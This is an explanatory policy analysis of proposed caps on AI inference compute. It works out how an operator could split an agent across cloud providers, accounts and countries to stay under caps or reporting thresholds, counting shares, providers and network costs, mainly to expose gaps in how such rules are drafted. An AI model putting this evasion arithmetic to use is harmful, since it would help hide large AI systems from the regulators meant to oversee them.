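# Splitting AI agents across cloud providers and countries to evade inference caps

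## What an inference cap limits and when a divided agent breaks it

An inference cap is a proposed legal limit on how much computation per second an AI system may use while it runs. The idea comes from compute governance, which regulates AI through the specialised chips it needs, on the theory that governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what software can do. Most work in compute governance concerns training, which produces an AI model. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question, write code or carry out a task. An operator who wanted to exceed an inference cap could try renting computing power in pieces, from several companies or in several countries, so that no single piece went over the limit. Whether this would break the law depends on what the cap counts.

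### Agents, chips and rented computing power

Engineers measure AI work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and its speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, performs 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) used leaked figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate the speed a model needs to keep up with human thought. At 560 trillion operations per token and about seven tokens a second, it needs a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. Aguirre put the general range at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, the nominal speed of one to ten H100s.

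One model working at a human pace is a small computing load, but an agent can be a very large one. In an agent, a model pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and many copies of the model, called workers, may run at once. One worker might search documents while others write and test code, and a coordinating worker hands out the tasks and assembles the results. Adding workers gets more done in an hour and uses more FLOP/s, roughly in proportion.

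Most AI developers rent computing from cloud providers because they need so much that maintaining their own data centers is impractical, as Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. These providers are attractive to regulators because they bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into an estimate of operations, and can cut a customer off at any time. Egan and Heim focused on model development, though, and mentioned oversight of computing for deployment only as a possible later tool.

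This arrangement does not tie a customer to one provider. A divided agent runs its workers on several providers, or in several countries, while they work on a single task.

### Aguirre's cap

The 2023 essay had already proposed a limit on how fast a neural network runs, alongside a limit on its training. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued for hard caps on both, so that AI systems neither become too powerful nor operate too quickly. The worry is that superintelligent systems might work hundreds of times faster than people and could also form groups larger and more effective than any collection of humans. A limit on training does little to prevent such groups, because an operator with one permitted model can run as many copies of it as the available chips can hold.

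*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that jurisdictions hosting AI systems impose a hard limit on the compute rate of model outputs, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s and adjustable later. A second limit of 10^27 FLOP would apply to the total computation behind any output. Developers would have to report compute totals to a regulator for any model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s or took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They would submit good-faith quarterly estimates at first and eventually attach cryptographically attested figures to each output.

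The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the nominal speed of about 101,000 H100s. By the human-pace estimate for GPT-4, that is enough for between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of a model that size. Chatbots and modest teams of agents would fall far below the cap. The reporting threshold corresponds to about 1,000 H100s. The chapter gives the same figure, but it also equates the threshold with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A B200 is not ten times as fast as an H100 on the same arithmetic, so the two figures match only if operations on shorter, less precise numbers count in full. Aguirre had noted in 2023 that measured performance can vary by a factor of ten or more with precision and chip design, and suggested standardising on 16-bit operations. A statute would have to specify how to count operations at different precisions, because otherwise two engineers acting in good faith could calculate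 speeds for the same agent that differ tenfold and disagree about whether it was legal.

The reporting duty also applies to different jurisdictions than the cap does. It applies to those where large-scale training takes place, while the cap applies to those that host AI systems. Read literally, these rules would leave a country with big data centers but no big training runs with a cap and no reports to enforce it. This is probably loose drafting, but such a country is an obvious place to put part of a divided agent.

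*Keep the Future Human* calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability but defends it as concrete and measurable. As chips got faster, the rule would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and better algorithms would do more with the same number of operations. The chapter cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If agents followed that trend, after three years an operator could do under the cap what had first required more than fifteen times the cap.

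### What the definitions count

The technical content of the cap lies in three definitions in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*.

The *compute causal graph* of an output is the set of digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. It includes the model's inference, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. An earlier computation with some physical path to the output is left out only if there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

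*Output Compute* is the total computation in the graph. The *Inference Compute Rate* is the speed at which Output Compute grows from one output to the next:

Inference Compute Rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

Training does not count toward this rate, because every output in the series includes the same training compute and only new operations add to the total. Suppose a coordinating worker delivers a result every ten seconds, and in each interval all the workers together perform 2 × 10^21 operations that contribute to that result. The rate is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the cap, regardless of where the chips are, who owns them, or how many contracts the operator used to rent them.

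Under this definition, a company that serves millions of unrelated conversations is not running a single system, because nothing computed for one customer affects another customer's answer. The cap applies separately to each causally connected system, and a company could run many such systems.

The cut-off for human input looks like the weakest part of the definition. If a person substantially rewrites one group of workers' output before another group receives it, the earlier computation no longer counts as part of the graph, but the definition does not specify how much rewriting is significant. An operator could exploit that, though awkwardly, because a person who really reads and rewrites the material slows the agent to human speed at that point, and limiting speed is much of the cap's purpose.

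For a single network running steadily, the *Appendixes* take the rate to be approximately the total speed of the cluster performing the inference. This approximation is sensible when one cluster does all the work. But if a regulator wrote it into law in place of the definition, the resulting rule would treat a divided agent differently than the definition does.

### Other limits on running AI, and whether any is law

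Aguirre is unusual in proposing a numerical cap on inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists one other ceiling in FLOP/s, which is 10^19 and comes from a plan by Miotti and colleagues. A ceiling on speed applies to hardware whatever it is used for, so it would restrict running AI as well as training it unless the text made an exception. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and deliberately keeps existing AI in use.

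Some recent American proposals would restrict how companies run AI without capping its speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring leading developers to devote a minimum share of their computing, such as 70%, to inference for outside customers, or to do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The AI Futures Project sees serving customers with existing models as the comparatively safe use of chips and AI that speeds up AI research as the danger, whereas Aguirre's cap is based on the view that a sufficiently large running system is dangerous in itself, whoever it serves.

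No country appears to have enacted an inference cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international compute proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation as of April 2026, and concluded that the metering they depend on did not yet exist in a form fit for governance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of inference computing among the things states might want to verify about one another, but verification alone would not limit either.

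The closest laws use computing thresholds to trigger duties rather than to limit speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings duties to notify, evaluate and report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, acknowledged that extra computation at inference can give a smaller model advanced capabilities, but left it out of thresholds aimed at developers because it happens downstream. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the same number as Aguirre's cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, but only required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above it.

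What follows about divided agents is therefore an analysis of draft rules. That has one advantage, which is that the drafting can still change.

### Compute structuring

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines *compute structuring* as splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation. The idea comes from banking, where a customer can avoid a mandatory report on a large cash transaction by splitting the sum into several deposits below the reporting threshold. This is called structuring, and American banking law makes the splitting itself an offence when its purpose is to escape the report. The paper compares compute structuring to money laundering and tax evasion, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had already done.

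Nearly all of this literature is about training. Seferis and Fist describe training runs that are split into consecutive jobs, spread over several accounts or providers that periodically exchange updates, or disguised as something else, such as a weather simulation. These forms need some adapting to apply to an agent at inference, and it helps to group the ways of splitting an agent by what each one prevents an observer from seeing.

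An operator can split an agent by account, opening several accounts with one provider. That provider holds all the records and only has to discover that the accounts belong together.

When an agent is split across providers, each company has a record of only its own share of the inference. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the same kind of split for training runs and predicts that it will be difficult to detect unless providers share information.

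Splitting an agent across countries may require only one provider with data centers abroad. A single company can then hold the records, but the law that applies to them differs by site, and some places may have no cap.

An operator can split the work over time by doing it in consecutive pieces. This is the natural way to get around a threshold on total computation, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. The operator stops training below the threshold, saves the partly trained model, and resumes under another account. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and most economical way to evade a training rule.

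A rate cap limits how fast an agent can run but not how much total work it can do, so spreading work over time doesn't evade it. For example, a task that needs 3.6 × 10^24 operations takes one hour for an agent running at ten times the cap and ten hours for an agent running at the cap. An operator who accepts the ten hours complies with the law, however many pieces the task is split into.

The argument assumes that the law measures speed over a short period. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on hardware capacity from caps on total operations, and notes that a budget of operations could reset at regular intervals. Such a budget limits only the average speed over each interval. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a day's allowance is 8.64 × 10^24 operations. If the law limited only the daily total, an agent could use it all in one hour by running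 at 24 times the cap, then sit idle for the rest of the day.

Aguirre's formula also averages computation over the time between outputs, which the operator can partly control. An agent that computes at 10^21 FLOP/s for ten seconds and then waits ninety seconds before delivering anything has a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. This may be acceptable, since the world receives its outputs no faster than it would from an agent computing steadily at that rate. But the workers' messages to one another are also outputs of AI models, so a statute would need to specify whether it measures the time between those messages or between the outputs the agent delivers to the world.

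### Evasion and avoidance

Tax lawyers distinguish evasion (breaking the law and concealing it) from avoidance (arranging one's affairs so that the law does not apply). Splitting an agent can be either, depending on how the cap is worded.

Under the causal-graph definition, an agent that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s in one building still exceeds it when split across five. Splitting changes only who can notice. The operator is hiding a breach, so a billing record, a traffic log or an employee who talks could each become evidence. Under a rule that measures each cluster or site separately, the same operator may have no breach to hide and could disclose the arrangement openly. Better detection would not help the regulator in that case. The regulator would need to amend the rule or, as banking rules do, make it an offence to split for the purpose of escaping it.

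The rules governments have actually tried apply to clusters. The 2023 American order covered single data centers with internal networking of 100 gigabits per second, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick. California's bill SB 1047 proposed the same figures. Fenwick pointed out that developers who distributed their computing might never trigger these thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the same problem for current proposals, also in the context of training.

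### One agent, five clouds, three wordings

In a hypothetical example, three countries have identically worded caps of 10^20 FLOP/s, and an agent runs at three times that rate, 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Its operator divides the workers equally among five providers, two in country A, two in country B and one in country C. Each provider's share runs at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 61,000 H100s. Because the caps are identical, whether the agent breaks one depends only on how they are worded.

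| The cap applies to | What the rule adds together | Speed that counts | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the causal graph of an output | all computation that could affect the agent's results | 3 × 10^20 | yes |
| a high-speed-connected cluster | chips that share fast links | 6 × 10^19 at each site | no |
| chips one entity controls, where control means directing the work | all five rentals | 3 × 10^20 | yes |
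| chips one entity controls, where control means running the data center | everything each provider operates | each provider's whole fleet | depends on the provider |

The causal graph gives the firmest answer, and the answer is the same in every country, because computation abroad can affect an output as easily as computation at home. A legislature wary of regulating beyond its borders might count only domestic computation. Countries A and B would then each find 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and a breach, while country C would find no breach. If each share ran in a separate country, the agent would be legal everywhere, because the rule would again depend on the site of the computation.

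In exchange, the definition requires somebody to prove that the five shares contributed to common results, which no provider can do from its own share. The presumption in favour of inclusion helps by requiring the operator to give a clear reason for leaving a computation out, but only after somebody has thought to compare the five shares.

The cluster wording comes from the example implementation in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, which requires stricter verification, including regular permission from a remote supervisor, for hardware in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The scheme applies its cap across the whole causal graph but checks hardware cluster by cluster. All five shares in the example are far above 10^18 FLOP/s, so each would need permission to run. Five supervisors could each grant that permission correctly even though the system as a whole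 was illegal. Someone would still have to add the five shares together to detect the violation.

A few more words in the definition would change the result. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a far lower limit for unmonitored hardware, 16 H100s, and counts chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The last criterion describes a divided agent fairly well. It gives the same answer as the causal graph and has the same drawback, because an inspector has to investigate what the chips are doing together rather than just measure the bandwidth of a cable.

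The third wording adapts a definition from a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which treats chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge that this usage is unconventional for inference and adopt it for brevity; they were not drafting a cap. In a law, the result would depend on what "control" means. If the customer who directs the work controls the chips, the five rentals are counted together and the agent exceeds the limit. If the company that runs the data center controls them, the agent's chips are counted as part of five separate providers' fleets, and any provider with more than about 101,000 H100s would be in breach through its ordinary business. Legislatures are unlikely to want that, so the customer's control is the reading to plan for.

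Even a cap on each operator's total use would only loosely track the size of individual agents. Two unrelated agents at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s each would put their common operator over the cap, though neither would exceed it alone. Two companies that ran one agent jointly, each renting half the computing power, could both stay under. An operator who rented through five subsidiaries would look like five entities until someone established who owned them. Baker and colleagues also discuss a simpler rule, a cap on the computing power an actor *owns*, which is easier to verify because it doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing. A tenant owns no chips, so that rule would not limit a divided agent of any size.

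## How many shares an evader would need

Suppose an operator wants every share of a divided agent to stay below some threshold. If the whole agent uses C FLOP/s and the threshold is T, then

number of shares > C ÷ T

An agent running at twice Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s must be split into three shares to keep each one below the cap, and into 201 to keep each one below the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s.

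The second number is much larger because the cap is 100 times the reporting threshold. An agent at k times the cap needs just over k shares to get under the cap and just over 100 × k to avoid reports. Under Aguirre's definition, splitting can only hide the agent, and it hides little if the operator still has to file three reports.

### Converting the cap into workers and chips

A model's active parameters are the stored numbers it uses to process each token. Each one takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Assume that each worker writes 100 tokens a second, and that it processes ten tokens of input (instructions, documents, results from other workers) for each token it writes. One worker then uses

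100 × 11 × 2 × 10^11 = 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

About 450,000 such workers reach the cap, and about 4,500 reach the reporting threshold.

This is more than the 10,000 to 100,000 human-speed copies of GPT-4 that follow from Aguirre's 2023 estimate, even though each worker here writes about fourteen times as fast. The discrepancy comes from the leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token. At two operations per parameter, that implies 280 trillion active parameters, far more than any known model has, so the figure is probably a thousand times too high. At 560 billion operations per token, a copy writing seven tokens a second needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow about 25 million such copies, not counting the compute needed to process input.

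Chips rarely reach their nominal speed. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumed that H100s in a large training run achieve 34% of it. At that utilization, the cap corresponds to about 297,000 H100s, rather than the 101,000 that nominal speed implies, and the agent at twice the cap occupies about 595,000. It needs 198,000 H100s from each provider if split three ways, and about 3,000 from each if split 201 ways. The real numbers could be higher, because utilization is often lower during inference than in training, as chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

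Because of utilization, the number of shares also depends on whether the law measures the chips' capacity or their actual use. The 595,000 H100s have a combined nominal speed of 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Under a capacity rule, the operator would need six shares to stay below the cap and 589 to stay below the reporting threshold. Capacity is also easier for a provider to measure, since the provider only has to know which chips it rented out. A capacity rule is therefore harder to evade by splitting, though it also counts chips that sit idle.

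### How the assumptions change the result

The estimate of 450,000 workers is sensitive to almost everything that went into it.

| Change to the example | FLOP/s per worker | Workers at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 × 10^14 | 450,000 |
| 20 billion active parameters | 4.4 × 10^13 | 2.3 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 2.2 × 10^15 | 45,000 |
| 250 output tokens a second | 5.5 × 10^14 | 180,000 |
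| 4.8 new input tokens per output token | 1.2 × 10^14 | 860,000 |
| 105 input tokens per output token | 2.1 × 10^15 | 47,000 |

The faster writing speed is realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly.

The last two rows show the effect of caching. An agent's workers reread the same instructions and history at every step, and a provider can store the intermediate results so that the model does not have to process that text again. Konrad's *Cost Rollup* gives the token bill for a job in which one coordinating agent directed 58 workers. They wrote 10.6 million tokens and drew 1.06 billion input tokens from the cache, while 0.2 million input tokens bypassed it entirely. The model also had to process about 51 million tokens when they were first written to the cache, a figure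 obtained by dividing Konrad's charges for cache writes by the per-token prices.

The model therefore processed about 4.8 new input tokens for each token it wrote. Without a cache, it would have processed about 105, and the same team would have used about 18 times as much computing. The example's ratio of ten lies between the two. These figures somewhat understate the computing in a cached job, because the model still has to compare each new token with the stored ones, and those comparisons add up when a worker has a very long history.

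None of these changes affects the number of shares. An agent at twice the cap needs three or 201 of them, whatever model it runs. The changes do affect how much the operator gains by evading the cap. An operator with good caching and a small model can run millions of workers legally, and may prefer improving the software to hiding from regulators.

### Number formats

The length of the numbers, in bits, can change the legal count itself. Shorter numbers are often good enough for inference, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

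The footnote in *Keep the Future Human* that gives 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s for the reporting threshold seems to mix formats. Using Nvidia's published speeds, without the optional shortcut that skips zeros, the figures for each format are:

| Number format | H100s for 10^18 FLOP/s | B200s for 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,011 | 444 |
| 8-bit | 505 | 222 |
| 4-bit | no direct support | 111 |

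The footnote's H100 figure matches the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, but its B200 figure matches the speed with 4-bit numbers, or with 8-bit numbers if the speedup from skipping zeros is included. When both chips use the same format, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so a provider with 200 B200s would be over the reporting threshold on the footnote's count but at less than half of it on a 16-bit count.

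A legislature could avoid this by weighting each operation by the bit length of its numbers. American export controls already do something similar with total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so that an H100 scores 15,824 at either 16 or 8 bits. But a weighted cap would let operators run more operations per second by using shorter numbers. An agent doing 2 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers would count as 10^20, exactly at the cap, and would not need splitting. If every operation counts equally, the same agent needs three shares.

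### The agent teams of 2026

Real teams are far below these numbers. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents running its Claude model had written in 11 days. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, an average of 6,300 a second. Sixty-three workers writing 100 tokens a second each would match that rate, so the example's writing speed is about right for this team.

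Under the example's other assumptions, the team used about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which about 41 H100s could supply at 34% utilization. This rate is 1/7,200 of the cap and 1/72 of the reporting threshold.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof two months later, in 28.7 hours and with a third as many output tokens. The team averaged about 19,000 tokens a second, or only 19 per agent. Some agents were presumably waiting for the proof checker or for one another. Under the same assumptions, the team used 4.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/2,300 of the cap. If all 1,000 agents had been writing at full speed, it would have used 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, still less than a quarter of the reporting threshold.

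Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so these estimates could be far off. But even if the model had a trillion active parameters and the November team reread all its input without a cache, at Konrad's ratio of 105 to one, the team would average about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is above the reporting threshold but only about 1/24 of the cap, so an operator running a team like this has no reason to split it.

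The gap could shrink quickly. Average output per second roughly tripled between the two runs, though two demonstration runs by one company don't establish a trend. For now, the cap would restrict only teams hundreds of times larger than the 1,000-agent team, even if all 1,000 agents were running at full capacity.

### Lower caps

A regulator would have to lower the cap far below its current level to affect agents like today's. The table keeps the reporting threshold at a hundredth of the cap and converts it to H100s at nominal 16-bit speed.

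| Cap (FLOP/s) | Workers at the cap | Reporting threshold (FLOP/s) | H100s at the reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 450,000 | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| 10^19 | 45,000 | 10^17 | 100 |
| 10^18 | 4,500 | 10^16 | 10 |
| 10^17 | 450 | 10^15 | 1 |

A cap of 10^17 FLOP/s would stop the 1,000-agent team from working at full speed, and the operator would need three shares to get round it. But the reporting threshold would then be 10^15 FLOP/s. A single H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) falls just short of that on 16-bit numbers, and a single B200 exceeds it. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that faster hardware will eventually bring "even individual GPUs" under its rules, but with this cap that would happen immediately. University labs and hobbyists would file reports along with anyone running a large agent, and a regulator would have to notice that three of those reports described parts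 of the same agent.

Lowering the cap also makes each share easier to obtain. At the original cap, an operator avoiding reports has to find thousands of H100s at each of 201 providers. At a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, a share is three H100s at 34% utilization, which almost any provider can supply. If the rule measured capacity, a share that small would have to be reported, and an operator could not hide even one B200 by splitting.

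The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a very low threshold by different means. It prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and has a nominal speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The rule does not cover individual chips, but the September Fermat team, at about 41 H100s, would have needed a monitored facility. An operator would need about 37,000 separate clusters of that size to run the agent at twice Aguirre's cap entirely outside such facilities. This threshold requires a far more intrusive system, in which nearly all serious AI computing takes place under inspection.

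### The ten-provider argument

*Governing Through the Cloud* contains the best-known argument that splitting is impractical, although it concerns training. Suppose a government sets its threshold slightly above the compute used to train current models. A meaningfully better generation typically needs about ten times as much, so a developer would have to use more than ten providers to train one secretly. Finding that many with enough capacity is "a formidable challenge", and doing so unnoticed is harder. If training compute keeps growing tenfold with each generation, the one after that would need more than a hundred providers.

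The argument that an evader would need ten providers assumes that only a tenfold increase in compute is worth cheating for. A developer gains little by exceeding a training threshold by half, because performance improves slowly with compute. But twice as many agents can do nearly twice as much work if the task divides well, as checking a long proof or searching a large body of code does. Their operator could therefore find it worthwhile to exceed an inference cap by half, which takes only two providers. This makes the ten-provider argument a weak defence of the inference cap itself.

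An evader needs far more shares to avoid reports than to stay under the cap. Any agent above the cap must be split into more than 100 shares to stay below the reporting threshold, even if it exceeds the cap only slightly. This is the strongest reason to set the reporting threshold well below the cap, and it doesn't depend on how capability grows with compute.

### How many providers there are

Whether needing 100 or 200 shares would stop an evader depends on how many providers are available. The research firm SemiAnalysis keeps the most detailed count of companies that rent out GPUs. *ClusterMAX 2.0* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) counted 209 in November 2025, up from 169 that March and 124 in October 2024. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracked 323 in September 2026. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching, but it is fairly clear that the number of providers is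 growing. An operator just above the cap would have needed 101 of the 124 providers known in 2024, and would now need 101 of 323.

Most of those companies are probably not realistic suppliers. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 and gave only 19 a medal rating. The ratings measure quality, not size, but a large agent needs reliable clusters too. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner’s Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* that Gartner's 2026 assessment of cloud AI infrastructure covers 17 companies. These include Huawei and Alibaba, which many Western operators could not or would not use.

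If an operator splits an agent across N providers and gives each provider one share just below T, the largest agent it can run without triggering a report is just under N × T.

| Providers used | Largest unreported agent (FLOP/s) | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's 17 | 1.7 × 10^19 | about a sixth |
| the 19 with medals | 1.9 × 10^19 | about a fifth |
| the 77 reviewed | 7.7 × 10^19 | about three quarters |
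| all 323 tracked | 3.2 × 10^20 | more than three times |

To exceed the cap without triggering a report, an operator would therefore have to use many providers that SemiAnalysis did not think worth reviewing. The last row assumes that every company on the list has enough chips to spare.

A share of the right size is an ordinary purchase. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) reports a reseller's example of a one-year deal for 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $5 an hour each, or about $45 million. At 34% utilization, those chips would run at roughly three quarters of the reporting threshold. The largest contracts cover roughly 100,000 GPUs, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Three contracts nearly that large, for about 87,000 B200s each, would be enough to run the agent at twice the cap while keeping every share below it. Few companies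 could sell a contract of that size, and each seller would know that it had an enormous customer.

A GPU shortage currently makes either plan harder. Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply "has gone to zero", and Measured AI describes large deals as individually negotiated multi-year contracts. An operator would have to compete with other AI companies for 201 such deals, or wait for a glut.

All of this assumes one share per provider. If providers did not connect the same customer's accounts, an operator could open ten or eleven accounts with each of the 19 medal-rated companies and have enough shares. Resellers like the one Haranas and Martin quoted complicate the count further, because a customer who buys through several of them may appear to have several suppliers when one provider supplies all the chips.

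## What dividing an agent costs in speed, traffic and money

The parts of a divided agent have to exchange information over the public internet or a leased line, both far slower than the cabling inside a data center. The effect on speed, traffic and spending depends on where the operator divides the work.

A language model is a stack of several dozen layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. Given a request, the model first reads the input, many tokens at a time, and stores some numbers about each token in a key-value (KV) cache. It then writes its output one token at a time, consulting the cache at each step. This gives the operator four places to divide the work:

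- between workers, which exchange only text
- between reading and writing, so that the KV cache has to travel
- between groups of layers, so that each token's half-processed numbers, called activations, have to travel
- within layers, so that chips at different sites have to combine partial results many times per token

The table compares them for the agent at twice Aguirre's cap, whose 900,000 workers each read 1,000 tokens and write 100 tokens per second. The figures are for a 60-layer model and two sites with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds (ms), roughly the delay between Europe and the eastern United States. An undivided worker takes 10 seconds to write 1,000 tokens.

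| Work divided | Bytes sent per token | Traffic for the whole agent (billion bits per second, Gbit/s) | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| between workers | 4, for a tenth of the tokens written | 0.3 | 10.1 seconds |
| between reading and writing | 10,000, for each token read | 72,000 | 10.1 seconds |
| between two groups of layers | 13,000, for each token read or written | 103,000 | 110 seconds |
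| within layers | 1.6 million, for each token read or written | 12 million | 100 minutes |

### Text between workers

A token of English text takes up about four bytes. If the workers pass a tenth of what they write to workers at other sites, the traffic is

900,000 × 100 × 0.1 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 288 million bits per second

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speed of 312 Mbit/s from a single machine in California to one in New Jersey. One such connection could carry all the messages of an agent running on about 595,000 H100s. Even if every token the workers read came from another site, the total traffic would be only 29 Gbit/s.

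Network delay hardly matters either. A worker takes five seconds to write a 500-token message, so another 50 ms in transit adds 1%, and the recipient can usually do something else while it waits. Dividing an agent this way uses almost no network capacity, so there is little traffic for anyone to notice.

### The KV cache between reading and writing

*An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, at about 1 GB per 100,000 tokens. The same tokens take up 400 KB as text. If one provider did all the agent's reading and another all its writing, the cache for 900 million tokens would have to pass between them every second, which is 72,000 Gbit/s. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, estimates 1,800 Gbit/s for a data center with 10,000 GPUs. That scales to a similar figure, about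 97,000 Gbit/s, for the chips that do this agent's reading.

At Amazon Web Services' (AWS) standard fee of $0.09 per GB sent to the internet, that traffic would cost $2.9 million an hour, nearly as much as the GPUs, which would cost about $3 million an hour at $5 each. The workers' text messages would cost about $12 an hour. Large customers can negotiate lower fees or lease their own lines, but that traffic would still be far more expensive than text.

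The split would also divide the computation very unevenly. Ten of every eleven tokens in the example are input, so the provider processing the input would run at 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, still well above the cap.

Engineers have other reasons to separate reading from writing, mainly that different chips suit each job. In the case study in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, 32 fast H200 chips read the long requests, while 64 less powerful H20s in another cluster read the short ones and wrote all the output. The link between the clusters carried an average of 13 Gbit/s, with a capacity of 100 Gbit/s. Throughput was 54% higher than with 96 H20s, but only about 15% higher at equal cost. These results are a forecast of how a live service would perform, calculated with a mathematical model from measured speeds.

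The arrangement works because Moonshot's model has an unusually compact cache. With MiniMax-M2.5, which has a more conventional design, one eight-GPU server reading 32,000-token requests produces about 60 Gbit/s of cache. But caches are shrinking fast. DeepSeek's previous generation of models needed 9 GB to cache 100,000 tokens, and the current one needs 1 GB.

A cache is sent only once per request, so a delay of about a second is tolerable. Ray and colleagues calculate that sending 1 GB over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 0.8 seconds and costs $0.09, whereas recomputing it on eight B200s takes about 15 seconds and costs $0.47. They assume that nothing else is using the link. *KVServe* (2026) measured a Llama 3.1 model on links of 10 to 50 Gbit/s and found that communication took up 16% to 60% of the time to complete a job. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) points out that a large cache can also delay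 smaller requests on a shared link. According to *Efficient KV Cache Migration for Geo-Distributed LLM Inference in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026), sending activations and rebuilding the cache from them halves the amount of data sent but requires some extra computing.

*KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) leaves the cache where it is and sends each request to a site that already holds a suitable one. The paper tests this with 14 workers on three continents, each with a complete copy of the model, and simulates 64 workers. Among the slowest 1% of requests, this method cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.3 to 14 compared with other ways of routing.

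A divided agent would probably keep each job at the provider where it started. An operator who moved jobs freely among providers would lose part of the saving from caching, about 18-fold in Konrad's example, and the repeated computing would count toward the cap.

### Activations between groups of layers

Dividing a model between layers, called pipeline parallelism, requires sending little data per token. Chen and colleagues measured 416 KB at each boundary for a batch of 32 requests, or 13 KB per token. The total is large only because data for every token the agent reads or writes has to cross each boundary.

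Delay is the more serious problem. A model can't begin a token until it has finished the previous one, so each new token requires a full round trip between the sites. A worker that needs 10 ms per token in one building needs 110 ms when its layers are split between continents, which slows it from 100 tokens a second to about nine. The chips can process other workers' tokens while they wait, so the agent's total output doesn't have to fall. But keeping it up would require about eleven times as many requests in progress at once, and enough memory for all their caches.

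Splitting a model into more stages adds communication time even inside one cluster. *FlexPipe* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that dividing a 66-billion-parameter model into 32 stages instead of four raised communication time from 6.3 to 65.1 ms.

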